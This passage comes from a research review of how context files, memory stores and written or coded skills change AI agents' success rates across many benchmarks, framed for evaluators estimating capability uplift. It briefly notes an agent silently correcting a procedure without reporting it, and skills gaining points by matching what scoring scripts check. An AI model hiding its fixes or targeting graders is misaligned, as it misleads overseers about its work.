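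The two studies provide stronger evidence against a large general benefit from ordinary context files than against a small one. Khatri calculates that an experiment of this size would detect a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time, and that detecting 10 points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Both studies used only Python, which is well represented in models' training data. Khatri also did not test notes containing facts that the agent cannot work out for itself, which is where notes should help most.

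### The cost of rediscovery

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) tests that case with four migrations, jobs that adapt existing code to a new set of rules. The rules were invented, so no model could have learned them in training. In 154 trials without the rules, no model completed a migration. With the rules in the prompt, 299 of 300 matched trials met at least 9 of the 12 requirements. Meeting nine requirements is easier than completing a migration, but the difference is still far larger than any in the context-file studies.

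A simple model reconciles these results. Suppose an agent succeeds at a rate k when it knows a fact and at a rate n when it doesn't, and that without a note it discovers the fact in time with probability p. Its success rate is then k with the note and pk + (1 − p)n without it. Subtracting one from the other gives:

uplift = (1 − p) × (k − n)

Suppose the laboratory's assistant completes 90% of builds when it knows the flag and none when it doesn't. If it can work out the flag from the error message in 80% of sessions, the note raises its completion rate by 0.2 × 90, or 18 percentage points. The note adds nothing if the flag is also in an introductory file that the assistant always reads.

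A note raises success only if the fact is hard to discover and the task depends on it. The fictional migrations meet both conditions, because the agent has almost no chance of discovering the rules unaided (p) and can't do the job without them. The block-making note also meets both, since few agents that started without notes discovered the trick within an hour. Most facts in a generated context file fail the first condition, because the agent can read them elsewhere. Khatri's near misses mostly fail the second, because the chance of success even with every fact about the repository (k) is also low when the agent can't write the code correctly.

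The model leaves out the time discovery takes. An agent that would eventually find the fact anyway can still finish sooner with a note, as Agent 1 did with its throwing technique. Because discovery takes time, p rises with the time allowed, and a note that matters to an agent with one hour may not help an agent with a week. An evaluator who wants to know how much danger a store adds should therefore look first for facts that are slow, expensive or risky to discover, such as the layout of a private network, rather than facts in public documentation.

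A note's length is also a weak indicator of its value. The context files in the ETH Zurich study averaged 641 words and had little effect, while the knowledge that Agent 2 lost fits in one sentence.

### Notes that are no longer true

The model also assumes that the note is correct, but facts about a working environment change. If the laboratory upgrades its software and the build needs a different flag, an assistant that follows the old note will run a command that fails. Without the note, it might have read the current instructions.

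*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a simulation where an agent had to choose the right tool for each of a series of tasks. At first the same tool kept working, so a record of past successes was useful. Then the simulation switched the accepted tool without announcing the change. Append-only memory, which keeps every old record in use, did well while its records were still correct. After the full reversal, an agent with this memory succeeded on only 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. In a second version, where the tools operated on real data files, the figures were 20.3% and 29.8%.

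Zhou and colleagues also tested a memory that files each record under a key, such as the type of task, and counts the results that support or contradict it. After enough contradictions, the software moves the record to an archive that the agent no longer sees. With this method, the success rate after the reversal was 95.0%, and most of the errors came in the first few tasks, before enough contradictions had accumulated.

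In these simulations, a fixed program made the choices instead of a language model, so they show what happens when an agent follows its notes, but not how often a real model would follow them. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues asked a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, questions about facts that had been revised. It answered 58.3% of them correctly when the memory kept old and new versions side by side, and 89.0% when the memory kept only the current version.

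They also derive the point at which outdated notes make a memory worse than none. Let ξ be the probability that the software retrieves an outdated value, η the probability that the agent then acts on it, and b the benefit from notes that are still correct. The memory does net harm when:

ξ × η > b

If the software retrieves the old flag half the time and the assistant follows it in 60% of those cases, the old note lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points. The store is worth keeping only if the rest of it raises the success rate by more than that.

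Language models follow outdated notes even when they also have current information. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had models cross a frozen lake, a grid of 64 squares where some squares are deadly holes. The agent's memory held one note per square, such as that a certain square was safe. The experimenters then changed a cluster of squares, which made about 14% of the notes false. At every step, the agent also received a text description of the whole current grid, so it didn't need its notes.

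| Model | Reached the goal with outdated notes | Reached the goal without notes | Died with outdated notes | Died without notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.8% | 74.4% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.4% | 53.6% | 49.6% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 74.8% | 83.2% | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |

False notes harmed GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the most and barely affected Qwen3.6, so the harm depends heavily on the model, and current models may be less affected. When GPT-4o first checked its notes against the grid and discarded those that conflicted, its death rate fell to 31.6%. Because the grid was fully visible, even true notes could add almost nothing, so the experiment measures only the harm from false ones.

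Coding agents can also defer to written statements over the evidence in the code. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, agents followed a written standard in all 39 trials where it conflicted with working code, even where that meant writing worse code. Outdated context files are common enough to have a name, "context rot", which *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) credits to Treude and Baltes.

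*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) recommends overwriting stored facts that get revised, such as addresses, settings and schedules. When old and new values appeared together, its agents sometimes averaged them, asked the user or chose the old one. But overwriting works only if something supplies the new value. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, a memory that replaced a record only after a new success did no better than append-only memory, because the agent kept using the old record while it kept failing.

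Automatic deletion can also remove facts the assistant still needs, and the laboratory must then repeat the work of discovering them. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a system in which a language model edits the store whenever new information arrives. With GLM-4.6 making the decisions, only 1.3% of facts had every version deleted. A smaller model also deleted facts that the new information hadn't mentioned.

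## How much do written procedures raise an agent's success rate?

An assistant with every relevant fact about the laboratory's server in its notes can still fail to restore the backups if it takes the steps in the wrong order or doesn't check the result. A written procedure specifies the order and the checks. Developers often store procedures as skills, and most of the measurements below come from experiments with skills.

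### How an agent finds and loads a skill

Every skill folder contains a file named SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name, a one-line description and then the instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. At the start of a session, the harness shows the model only the names and descriptions. If a skill seems to fit the task, the model opens the full instructions, and then any other files it needs. The laboratory's seven-step checklist could become a skill with the description "Restore the server's backups after a failed run". An assistant that is plotting data would see only that skill's name and description.

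Li and colleagues counted about two million public skills in spring 2026, up from 37,000 in their January snapshot. Among the 767,000 they could download, the median instruction file was about 1,200 tokens (roughly 900 words), and 60% of the folders contained no other file. Most public skills are therefore written procedures without separate programs.

Agents don't always open the skills they are given. In the SkillsBench trials, GPT-5.5 in Codex opened a skill written for the task in 99% of runs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands did so in 46%. The harness also matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the skills in 90% of runs in Gemini CLI, Google's own harness, and gained 24.8 points from them. In OpenHands, it opened them in 54% of runs and gained 19.0 points.

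### Procedures written by experts

SkillsBench tests how much good written procedures, or "skills", help agents on 87 tasks in eight fields. Most of the tasks would take a specialist between one and four hours. Li and colleagues ran 18 pairings of model and harness on every task, three times without skills and three times with curated skills, which contributors had written from professional experience or taken from public collections. A fixed script checked each result. On average, the pairings passed 33.9% of runs without skills and 50.5% with them, a gain of 16.6 points. Every pairing improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) to 25.7 points (GLM 5.1).

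| Field | Uplift (points) | Without skills | With skills | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | +28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | +24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | +18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | +15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | +14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | +12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
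| Software engineering | +11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | +9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues attribute the differences to training data, which contain a lot of software and mathematics but fewer specialized scientific procedures. In one task, agents had to identify which river-monitoring stations were at risk of flooding. Without skills, they improvised their own statistical methods and passed 1.9% of runs. With a skill that gave them the US Geological Survey's standard method and the function calls to carry it out, they passed 68.5%.

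The cybersecurity figure matters most for safety, but it comes from only seven tasks. The intrusion-detection task, which went from no successes to 81.5%, accounts for almost 12 of the 18.9 points. Agents did slightly worse with skills on two other security tasks, one that used the network-monitoring program Suricata and one that required repairing a known flaw in remote-login software. The results show that a written procedure can make a large difference in security work, but these three tasks are defensive, so they don't measure how much a procedure would help an attacker. The natural science tasks consist of analysis on a computer, so their large uplift isn't evidence about dangerous laboratory work either.

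The leakage checks described earlier make it unlikely that the skills simply contained the answers, and only 87 of 400 submitted tasks passed the whole review. Still, when Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains, they found that effective skills often specified the exact file format or mathematical property that the scoring script checked. Such details may be part of good professional practice, but some of the gains probably come from knowing what the test requires.

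The average of 16.6 points also doesn't estimate what an ordinary skill adds to an ordinary task, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter of their quality scale. In *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on the same 87 tasks and 520 others, all with human-written skills. Over the full set, every model gained only a little. SkillsBench's selection matters less for an inability argument, though, because the dangerous task on which a procedure helps most could resemble the flood analysis more than the average task.

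Skills raised pass rates by an average of 0.7 points on the five SkillsBench tasks with the longest documentation, compared with 21.5 points on tasks with documentation of standard length. Thirteen of the 87 tasks had lower pass rates with skills than without. In the runs that Li and colleagues examined, the skill often led the agent to a heavier method than the task needed, or to a tool that the agent couldn't debug.

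### Procedures that agents write before trying

Controlling which skills people add to the store would do little to keep dangerous procedures out if the agent could write equally good ones itself. Li and colleagues tested whether an agent could do this by having it inspect a task and its files and write a reusable skill without solving the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with only that skill.

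| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Some of them were wrong. In one task, the agent had to work out an object's mass from a 3D scan, and it confidently wrote in its skill that the scan was in millimeters. In a later session, the agent ran the skill's bundled script without questioning it and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill contained a warning against that assumption. The example is not clear-cut, though, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the scoring script to accept millimeters as well.

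Other problems were unrelated to the skills' content. In Claude Code, the agent sometimes used up the run writing the skill and never produced a solution. In Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 of the 12 runs that Li and colleagues audited showed no sign that the agent had noticed the skill it wrote. An unopened skill shouldn't lower the pass rate by 11 points, so part of the drop in those two harnesses remains unexplained. The experiment is good evidence that agents didn't match the experts by writing their own skills, but weaker evidence that the agents' skills were harmful.

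### Procedures learned from experience

Agents do better when they write procedures after seeing what works. *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) took successful logs from the training tasks of ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and had a model summarize them as general scripts. For each new chore, the software retrieved the stored items from the most similar training tasks. The scripts alone raised GPT-4o's success on the test chores from 42.1% to 56.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 35.0% to 53.6% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 41.3% to 61.9%. With both the scripts and the full logs, all three agents succeeded on 75 to 78% of chores, and GPT-4o needed about 15 steps instead of 24.

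The result only partly carried over to a second benchmark, TravelPlanner, where the agent plans a trip. With scripts and logs, GPT-4o's score for common sense rose from 71.9 to 79.9, but its score for meeting hard constraints, such as a budget, fell from 12.9 to 9.8. Claude's score on hard constraints also fell, while Qwen's rose. These models date from 2024, and the large gains on household chores may partly reflect how often they wandered around the simulated house without that help.

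*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) used newer models and feedback of the kind a working agent might receive. Its agents served simulated bank customers in 97 tasks. The bank's rules were spread over about 700 documents, which every agent could search. An attempt succeeded if the bank's database ended in the correct state. Each agent went through all the tasks four times. In one condition, the agent kept nothing between rounds. In another, it found out only whether each attempt had succeeded, and wrote down a lesson. In a third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, and turned this into a rule of the form "when this happens, do that".

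Mistral Large succeeded on 6.4% of attempts with no memory, 10.3% when it learned from the verdicts and 17.0% when it learned from corrections. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% with no memory to 39.7% with corrections. Tablan and colleagues didn't test it with verdicts alone. None of these gains is likely to be due to chance. Without memory, Mistral Large failed 84 tasks in all four rounds. It solved 22 of those at least once with corrections, and five with verdicts alone.

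However, every round used the same 97 tasks, and the corrections contained the solution. Tablan and colleagues argue that the agents weren't just replaying answers, since each conversation with a simulated customer went differently and the agent had to recognize when a rule applied. But their results show little benefit beyond the original task. By the end of the first round, an agent with memory could draw on lessons from most of the other tasks, yet Mistral Large solved about as few tasks in that round with memory (5 with verdicts, 9 with corrections) as without it (6). Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent handles a situation it has met before, whereas Fang and colleagues tested new chores of familiar types.

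Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for the company that makes the memory software they tested, and they ran each condition only once. Results from other experiments on learned procedures vary. *Learning by Doing* (2026) tested the memory company Zep's own product and found that skills written from verified successes raised pass rates in all 26 comparisons. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) found that skills extracted from agents' work records helped in some fields and significantly lowered success in others.

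### Why feedback makes the difference

The failure of self-written skills in SkillsBench is compatible with the gains from experience, because the two kinds of procedure contain different information. An agent that writes a checklist before attempting a task can draw only on its weights and the task's files, which it would have had anyway. If it holds a mistaken belief, the checklist turns that belief into an instruction. An agent that writes the checklist after an attempt can also include evidence of what worked, which a fresh session would otherwise have to rediscover.

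*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested plans and skills on the same 26 command-line tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 50.0% of runs with no stored help, 47.7% with a short plan based only on the task's instructions, and 79.2% with a skill distilled from five successful past runs. The plan had only three to five steps, so the skill's greater detail may explain some of the gap between the two.

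Whether the past runs had succeeded mattered as much as having past runs at all. Jiang and colleagues built skills from different mixtures of successful and failed runs and tested them with two agents on three benchmarks. Skills from five successful runs raised the success rate in all six cases, by 11 to 29 points. Skills from five failed runs lowered it in all six, by 2 to 11 points. When the runs were mixed, the model writing the skill needed the outcome of each run. On one benchmark, with three successes and two failures, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 74.6% of runs using a skill written with the outcomes and 40.0% using one written without them. As in the banking experiment, the agents faced the same tasks the skills came from.

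Rewriting an existing procedure without feedback carries a similar risk. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) compares two ways to shorten curated skills. A program that only deleted sentences left the success rate unchanged, but a language model's rewrite lowered it by 5.0 to 13.3 points.

Feedback isn't always enough, because the agent has to interpret it. Yang and colleagues had small models revise a skill five times, each time with a log of the last attempt and the scoring program's output. With only this feedback, the smallest model, Gemma-4-E4B, scored lower after every revision than it had at the start. It finished above its starting score when it also had a guide to the mistakes that weak models commonly make with skills.

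### Steadier work or new knowledge?

Jiang and colleagues tested whether skills give agents new abilities or mainly make success more reliable. They gave agents the same past runs as either cleaned logs or a skill distilled from them, and compared both with having no memory. Across 528 matched sets of three runs, the agents succeeded in 59.1% of cases with no memory, 55.9% with the logs and 61.9% with the skill.

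The skill's lead over the logs was 6.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.4, so the form in which an agent stores its experience probably matters. Its lead over no memory was only 2.8 points, with an interval from −2.3 to 8.0, which is compatible with no benefit. But each matched set contains only one run per condition, and half of the skills came mostly or entirely from failed runs. The paper also reports success rates over all the runs, about five for each task and condition. Averaged over the three benchmarks and all the mixtures, these rates were about 11 points higher with skills than with no memory for each of the two agents.

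A language model then compared the runs in each set and labeled how the skill had affected the agent's work. It judged that the skill had steadied the work in 65.7% of cases, by providing a usable order of steps, a checklist or a way to verify the result, and had supplied knowledge the agent lacked in 4.5%. Consistent with this, failures to set up the working environment fell from 5.3% of runs without memory to 0.2% with skills, while errors in the logic of the solution barely changed, from 8.3% to 7.4%. Skills also introduced a new problem, as the agent misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of runs.

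Jiang and colleagues chose tasks on which the agent had both succeeded and failed without memory, so it already knew enough to complete every one. Their 4.5% therefore doesn't show that procedures rarely add new capability. Measuring how often a procedure supplies missing knowledge requires including tasks the agent can't complete unaided, and SkillsBench has several. One required comparing the investments that hedge funds report to the US financial regulator. No run passed without skills, but 68.5% passed with a skill that explained where to find the filings and how to read them. On a factory-scheduling task, the pass rate rose from zero to 55.6% with skills.

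### Finding the right procedure in a large library

An agent that has worked for months may hold hundreds of procedures, which could make the useful ones harder to find. Jiang and colleagues mixed the skills that SkillsBench assigns to a task with others, in libraries of 5 to 100 skills, and recorded which ones the agents opened. Precision, the share of opened skills that belonged to the task, fell from 29.6% in the smallest libraries to 3.3% in the largest, but the average success rate hardly changed, going from 36.4% to 39.3%.

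One reason is that the agents opened many skills and usually found the right ones. With 100 skills in the library, they still opened 54 to 74% of those that belonged to the task. Related skills can also help even when the benchmark doesn't assign them to the task.

A less encouraging explanation for the stable success rate is that the skills may have added little even in the smallest libraries. The experiment did not test agents without skills, but Li and colleagues had done so earlier. They measured a success rate of 36.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI with no skills, and 60.8% with only the right ones. In this experiment, the same pairing succeeded on about 36 to 39% of runs at every library size. The comparison is rough because the two studies may differ in their exact tasks and settings. If it holds, a handful of irrelevant skills was enough to remove most of the benefit, so larger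 libraries could do little further harm.

Either way, a large library does little to stop an agent from using a dangerous skill. An agent that opens most of the relevant skills in a library of 100 could also open a dangerous one, and a user who knows which skill to use can name it.

### Do stronger models gain less?

The SkillsBench results show no steady decline in the uplift from written procedures between weaker and stronger pairings. Such a decline would be expected if models were coming to know most procedures from training. Across the 18 pairings, the correlation between the pass rate without skills and the uplift is about −0.03. The six weakest pairings gained 17.2 points on average, the middle six 19.2 and the strongest six 13.4. The strongest had less room to improve. GPT-5.5, the best model without skills, gained 15.8 points in OpenHands and 19.7 in Codex.

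Other studies differ on whether weaker or stronger models gain more. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of investment work scored from 0 to 1, curated skills raised GPT-4.1's score by 0.405, but raised the newer GPT-5.4's by 0.091 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 0.125. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, cites several experiments in which weaker models gained relatively more, but treats the pattern as a hypothesis because the experiments differ so much. In *SkillBoost* (2026), larger models gained more on ALFWorld, and in the banking experiment Claude Sonnet 5 gained more points from corrections than the much weaker Mistral Large.

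These findings make sense if the uplift from a given procedure rises and then falls as models improve. A very weak model can't follow the procedure, a somewhat better one can follow it but couldn't have worked it out, and a strong one no longer needs it. Yang and colleagues document the first case using 103 tasks they selected because skills helped stronger models clearly more than weak ones. In 86% of the weak models' failed runs, the model had violated a requirement stated in the skill. The strongest models gained 29.2 points on those tasks and the weak ones 1.2, but that gap comes from how the tasks were selected. Over all 607 tasks, which included runs with Claude Opus 5, the researchers found no clear relationship between a model's strength and its gain.

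Some late-2026 models seem to consult stored lessons less often. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on machine-learning and chip-programming tasks, giving them 50 or 100 attempts at each task and a score after every attempt. The open model gpt-oss-120b consulted six or seven stored lessons per attempt, GPT-6 Luna one or two, and GPT-6 Sol about one in every two attempts. Keeping lessons improved results by a relative 2.1% on average across the three models. This small effect may not apply to an agent that gets one try, because the agents without lessons could still see their most recent attempts and had dozens of chances to rediscover what worked.

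Procedures written by a strong model can also help a weaker one. Mistral Large succeeded on 28.9% of banking attempts when it read the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had accumulated, compared with 17.0% when it learned from its own corrections and 6.4% with no memory. Mistral's rules also raised Sonnet's rate, from 24.8% to 31.4%. In *SkillCommit* (2026), skills written by two larger models raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 20.8 and 26.3 points on average. If only the agent under test fills the store, an evaluator therefore can't estimate the most the store could add, because a user may copy in procedures from a better agent.

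The files can also outlast the model that reads them. If the laboratory switches its assistant to a stronger model and keeps the files, a checklist that the old model couldn't follow may start to work without any edits.

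## Does storing a procedure as runnable code add more than storing it as text?

Some SkillsBench skills contained scripts as well as written instructions, so the results don't show which format produced the gains. The laboratory's assistant has its backup repair stored as both a seven-step checklist and a script. When it uses the checklist, the harness adds the text to the model's input, and the model works out a command for each step and reads the result before moving on. When it uses the script, the model issues one command and the computer carries out all seven steps. *SoK* (2026), an overview of agent skills, makes the same distinction: text skills go into the model's input, while code skills run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer.

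The model can make a mistake at any step of the checklist. The script issues the same commands on every run, so the model doesn't have to reason through them again. The assistant can also test the script before saving it. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) points out that a faulty program returns an error trace, while a written procedure can't be checked until an agent tries to follow it. Even then, the agent may correct a mistake in the text without reporting it, so its success is weaker evidence that the text is right. But if the server changes and the script's commands stop working, the script will still issue them.

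### Voyager's library of programs

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early agent built on stored code, which played the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 chose its own goals, such as crafting a stone shovel, and wrote a short program to reach each one. The harness ran the program in the game and returned any errors, and GPT-4 revised it for up to four rounds. If a second copy of GPT-4 judged that the program had reached the goal, the harness saved it with a description. Whenever GPT-4 wrote a new program, the harness gave it the five most relevant saved ones to build on.

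Without the library, Voyager made wooden and stone tools about as quickly as with it. But it needed 29 rounds of prompting to make iron tools instead of 21, and its discoveries tended to level off in the later stages. Only the full system made diamond tools, and it did so in one of three runs.

The experimenters then moved the agent to a new world and set it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. It succeeded in all 12 attempts with its library and in 11 without it, so the library mainly saved time. For example, it cut the rounds needed to make a golden sword from 30 to 18. The library made more difference to AutoGPT, a simpler agent that also used GPT-4, which failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in four with Voyager's programs. The samples are small, and the tests compared stored code only with having no library, so they don't show whether written notes would have helped as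 much.

Agents now write similar libraries for controlling robots. In *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026), Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 used tools they had written to generate more than 96% of their actions in later rounds. Other models in the study wrote few tools but still spent less time reasoning as the rounds went on, which suggests notes can save some of the same effort.

### How much of the gain comes from testing?

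An agent can gain a lot from procedures that it only reads. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop and a discussion forum. After each task that a model judged successful, the agent wrote a reusable workflow. Each step contained a description, some reasoning and an action in code, but the agent never ran a workflow as a program. With GPT-4, workflows raised the success rate from 15.0% to 35.5% and reduced the average number of steps per task from 7.9 to 5.9. A rival system with 14 workflows written by human experts completed 33.0% of the tasks.

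*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with one that stores programs. The program-storing agent turned each apparently successful session into short functions, such as one that searches the shop for a named product. To test a new function, the agent rewrote the session's actions to call it, cut any actions after the last call, and ran the rest. It made the cut because the original session ended by sending the right answer, and repeating that step would have made a broken function appear to work. The agent kept a function only if a model judged that the new run had solved the task and every call had changed the web page.

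With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent succeeded on 32.7% of WebArena tasks with no skills, 36.3% with text workflows and 40.4% with programs. Programs therefore added 7.7 percentage points over no skills and 4.1 over text. The paper's figures for these gains, 23.5% and 11.3%, are relative.

The researchers then used the shopping website to separate the effect of testing from the effect of format:

| What the agent stored | How the agent used it | Success rate |
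|---|---|---|
| Untested text | Read it | 32.6% |
| Tested programs | Read them | 36.4% |
| Tested programs, rewritten as text | Read them | 39.0% |
| Tested programs | Ran them | 40.1% |

Most of the gain came from testing. Tested text scored 6.4 points higher than untested text, while running the programs added only another 1.1 points, or roughly two tasks. Programs that the agent could only read did worse than the same content in plain text, partly because the agent kept trying to call them. The gain from testing may be closer to 4 points, because the text-workflow agent scores 34.8% on this website in the paper's main results, not 32.6%.

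However, the tested text in this experiment began as code, and the agent could check that code only by running it. So code may help produce reliable procedures even if the agent later reads them as text. The test was also hard to pass. New programs passed in 15.6% of turns, while the text-workflow agent added new workflows in 31.4%.

Testing had a larger effect in *WebXSkill* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), where a GPT-5 agent used stored skills that pair a program with an explanation of each step. On 154 WebArena tasks, the agent succeeded on 59.7% without skills and 69.5% with skills whose programs had run successfully in a test environment. When the researchers skipped that test, success fell to 55.2%, lower than with no skills. In the Minecraft experiments, removing the check on whether a program had reached its goal reduced the number of items Voyager found by 73%, although that check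 also determined when the agent moved on to its next goal.

An agent can make up for weak testing by monitoring its programs after it saves them. *FlowEvo* (Ren, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves programs from successful runs and stops using one if tasks go worse with it than without it. The agent succeeded on 85.6% of ALFWorld's household chores. Dropping the requirement that a program come from a successful run lowered the success rate by 1.5 points, and reversing a fifth of the pass and fail verdicts lowered it by 1.7. Neither drop was statistically significant.

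### The same task with text and with code

Ren and colleagues also compared the two formats on 71 programming exercises for which the agent already had a suitable stored program. GPT-4o-mini passed 81.7% with nothing stored, 85.9% when it ran the stored program and 87.3% when it read a text workflow instead. Text beat code by one exercise and no storage by four, differences that could easily be chance. The difference in token use is clearer, with text averaging 378 tokens per exercise, 85% more than code's 204.

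Text did slightly better than code in a much larger comparison. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, tested 11 models on three benchmarks covering office work, data analysis and the use of everyday apps. When the agent saved one skill for each stage of a task, its success rate rose from 24.8% without skills to 26.7% with text and 25.3% with code. When it saved one skill for each whole task, its success rate fell from 22.1% without skills to 20.9% with text and 18.0% with code.

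But the software in that study only removed programs that failed to load. It didn't test whether they worked, and some came from tasks the agent had failed. The results therefore compare untested text with untested code. Untested code may well be riskier, because a model can notice a mistake in a note, while a program repeats it. The averages also include several very weak models. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the 11, and one skill per stage, the agent averaged 63.6% without skills, 64.0% with text and 66.2% with code.

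The cleanest comparison uses the same tested programs in every condition. *VisualCoding* (Liu, Jin and Li, 2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write programs for families of visual puzzles, such as restoring a cut-up photograph or finding the route with the fewest turns through a maze. The model revised each program repeatedly using puzzles with known answers. The study then varied how the model used the finished programs on two sets of new puzzles.

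| How the agent used the stored programs | TIR-Bench | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 62.9% | 37.2% |
| Read them as written procedures | 69.4% | 44.4% |
| Called them when it chose to | 73.2% | 44.9% |
| Received their results and gave its own answer | 75.5% | 45.5% |
| The harness returned their answers directly | 76.3% | 47.1% |

Written procedures provided about half of the full gain on TIR-Bench and almost three-quarters on MIRA, so a rule to delete only code files could leave much of the benefit in place. The rest of the gain came from leaving fewer decisions to the model. The agent still sometimes overruled the program's result, and on TIR-Bench this turned ten correct results into wrong answers and corrected only four wrong ones.

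The programs also solved puzzles that the model seemed unable to solve alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed 194 TIR-Bench questions in all four recorded attempts without stored programs. The programs answered 88 of them, 81 correctly. These puzzles suit code particularly well, because a program can measure an image and search every possible route. Code may add less on work that requires judgment at each step.

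### When the environment changes

A program for a website usually clicks on particular parts of a page, so it can fail when the site's design changes. In the *WebXSkill* experiments, 77% of the stored programs' runs succeeded, with rates ranging from 96% on the shopping website to 52% on a complicated content-management site. In many of the failures on the content-management site, the program had already done its job and failed only on a final click meant to close a menu. The agent still completed 80% of the affected tasks.

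Explanations of the steps help an agent recover from failures that matter. Removing them but keeping the programs lowered GPT-5's success rate from 69.5% to 60.4%. Without the programs, GPT-5 read the steps and carried them out itself, and it succeeded on 68.8% of tasks, only one task fewer than when it ran the programs. Qwen3.5-122B did better by following the steps (53.9%) than by running the programs (48.7%), which the researchers attribute to its difficulty recovering when a program failed. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B also did better with the steps, but Qwen3.6-35B did slightly better with the programs.

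Written steps can also help on websites other than the ones they were written for. On tasks from 11 live websites, GPT-5 succeeded on 71.9% without skills, 86.1% with programs made for those websites and 85.1% when it read skills from WebArena as guidance. The paper concludes that guidance transfers to new websites while fixed scripts don't, but it doesn't report testing the WebArena scripts on the live sites.

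Wang, Gandhi and colleagues tested stored programs on new websites, with ten tasks on each. One function sorted products through a drop-down menu, so it didn't work on the website of the retailer Target, which opens a sidebar for sorting. The agent usually recognized such mismatches and avoided the function, and its product-search function still worked. The agent with programs succeeded more often than the agent with text workflows on the shopping site (90% against 80%) and the forum (76.7% against 56.7%), and slightly less often on the map site (93.3% against 100%). So a new environment makes some programs useless, but a capable agent may lose little if it can tell which ones.

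### Long and repeated tasks

The advantage of running code grows with the number of actions in a task. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues tested this with longer tasks on the WebArena websites, such as changing both the billing and the delivery address after a move. They scored each agent by the share of checkpoints it reached. Averaged over the five websites, the agent reached 41% of checkpoints in 24.5 steps without skills, 59% in 20.6 steps with text workflows, and 80% in 15.0 steps with programs. On the change of address, the agent without skills hit its 50-step limit, the agent with text workflows finished in 27 steps, and the agent with programs finished in four.

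Stored programs can also greatly reduce the tokens an agent uses on repeated work. In one run through 134 ALFWorld chores, Ren and colleagues' agent ran a stored program directly on 101 chores and succeeded on 99 of them. Across three runs, it used about 9,300 tokens per chore, while three other methods used around 30,000 or more. One of those methods stores lessons as text and succeeded on 46.3% of chores, but it differs from Ren and colleagues' agent in too many ways to isolate the effect of format.

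For a single backup repair, the laboratory may not care whether its assistant follows a checklist or runs a script. The choice matters more when an agent repeats an operation on thousands of machines, because each attempt takes fewer resources with a script and the model has fewer chances to make a mistake. The same applies to an attack, although none of these experiments measured one. An evaluator who compares the two formats on one short task could therefore find almost no uplift from code and miss most of its effect at scale.

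### Programs that a weaker model couldn't write

A model following a checklist must be able to carry out every step, but a model using a script only has to run it with the right inputs. A weaker model should therefore be able to use programs it couldn't have written. An early sign of this came from another Minecraft agent, *Odyssey* (2024), which used an 8-billion-parameter model. Without its library of ready-made skills, the model was largely unable to produce working code.

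Liu and colleagues tested the idea directly by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs to other models. Across four sets of visual puzzles, the programs raised average scores from 66.8% to 76.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro itself, from 43.4% to 68.6% for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and from 34.7% to 63.7% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best rival method, which gave Flash-Lite written guidance learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro's work, raised its average to 53.8%. However, when the harness accepts a program's answer, it bypasses the model completely, so the gains show what a system built on a weak model can do rather than how well the model chooses and uses programs.

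Evidence also comes from tasks that take many steps. In *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-9B completed 98.5% of ALFWorld chores with a library of compiled skills that GPT-4o had produced. GPT-4o itself completed 96.3%.

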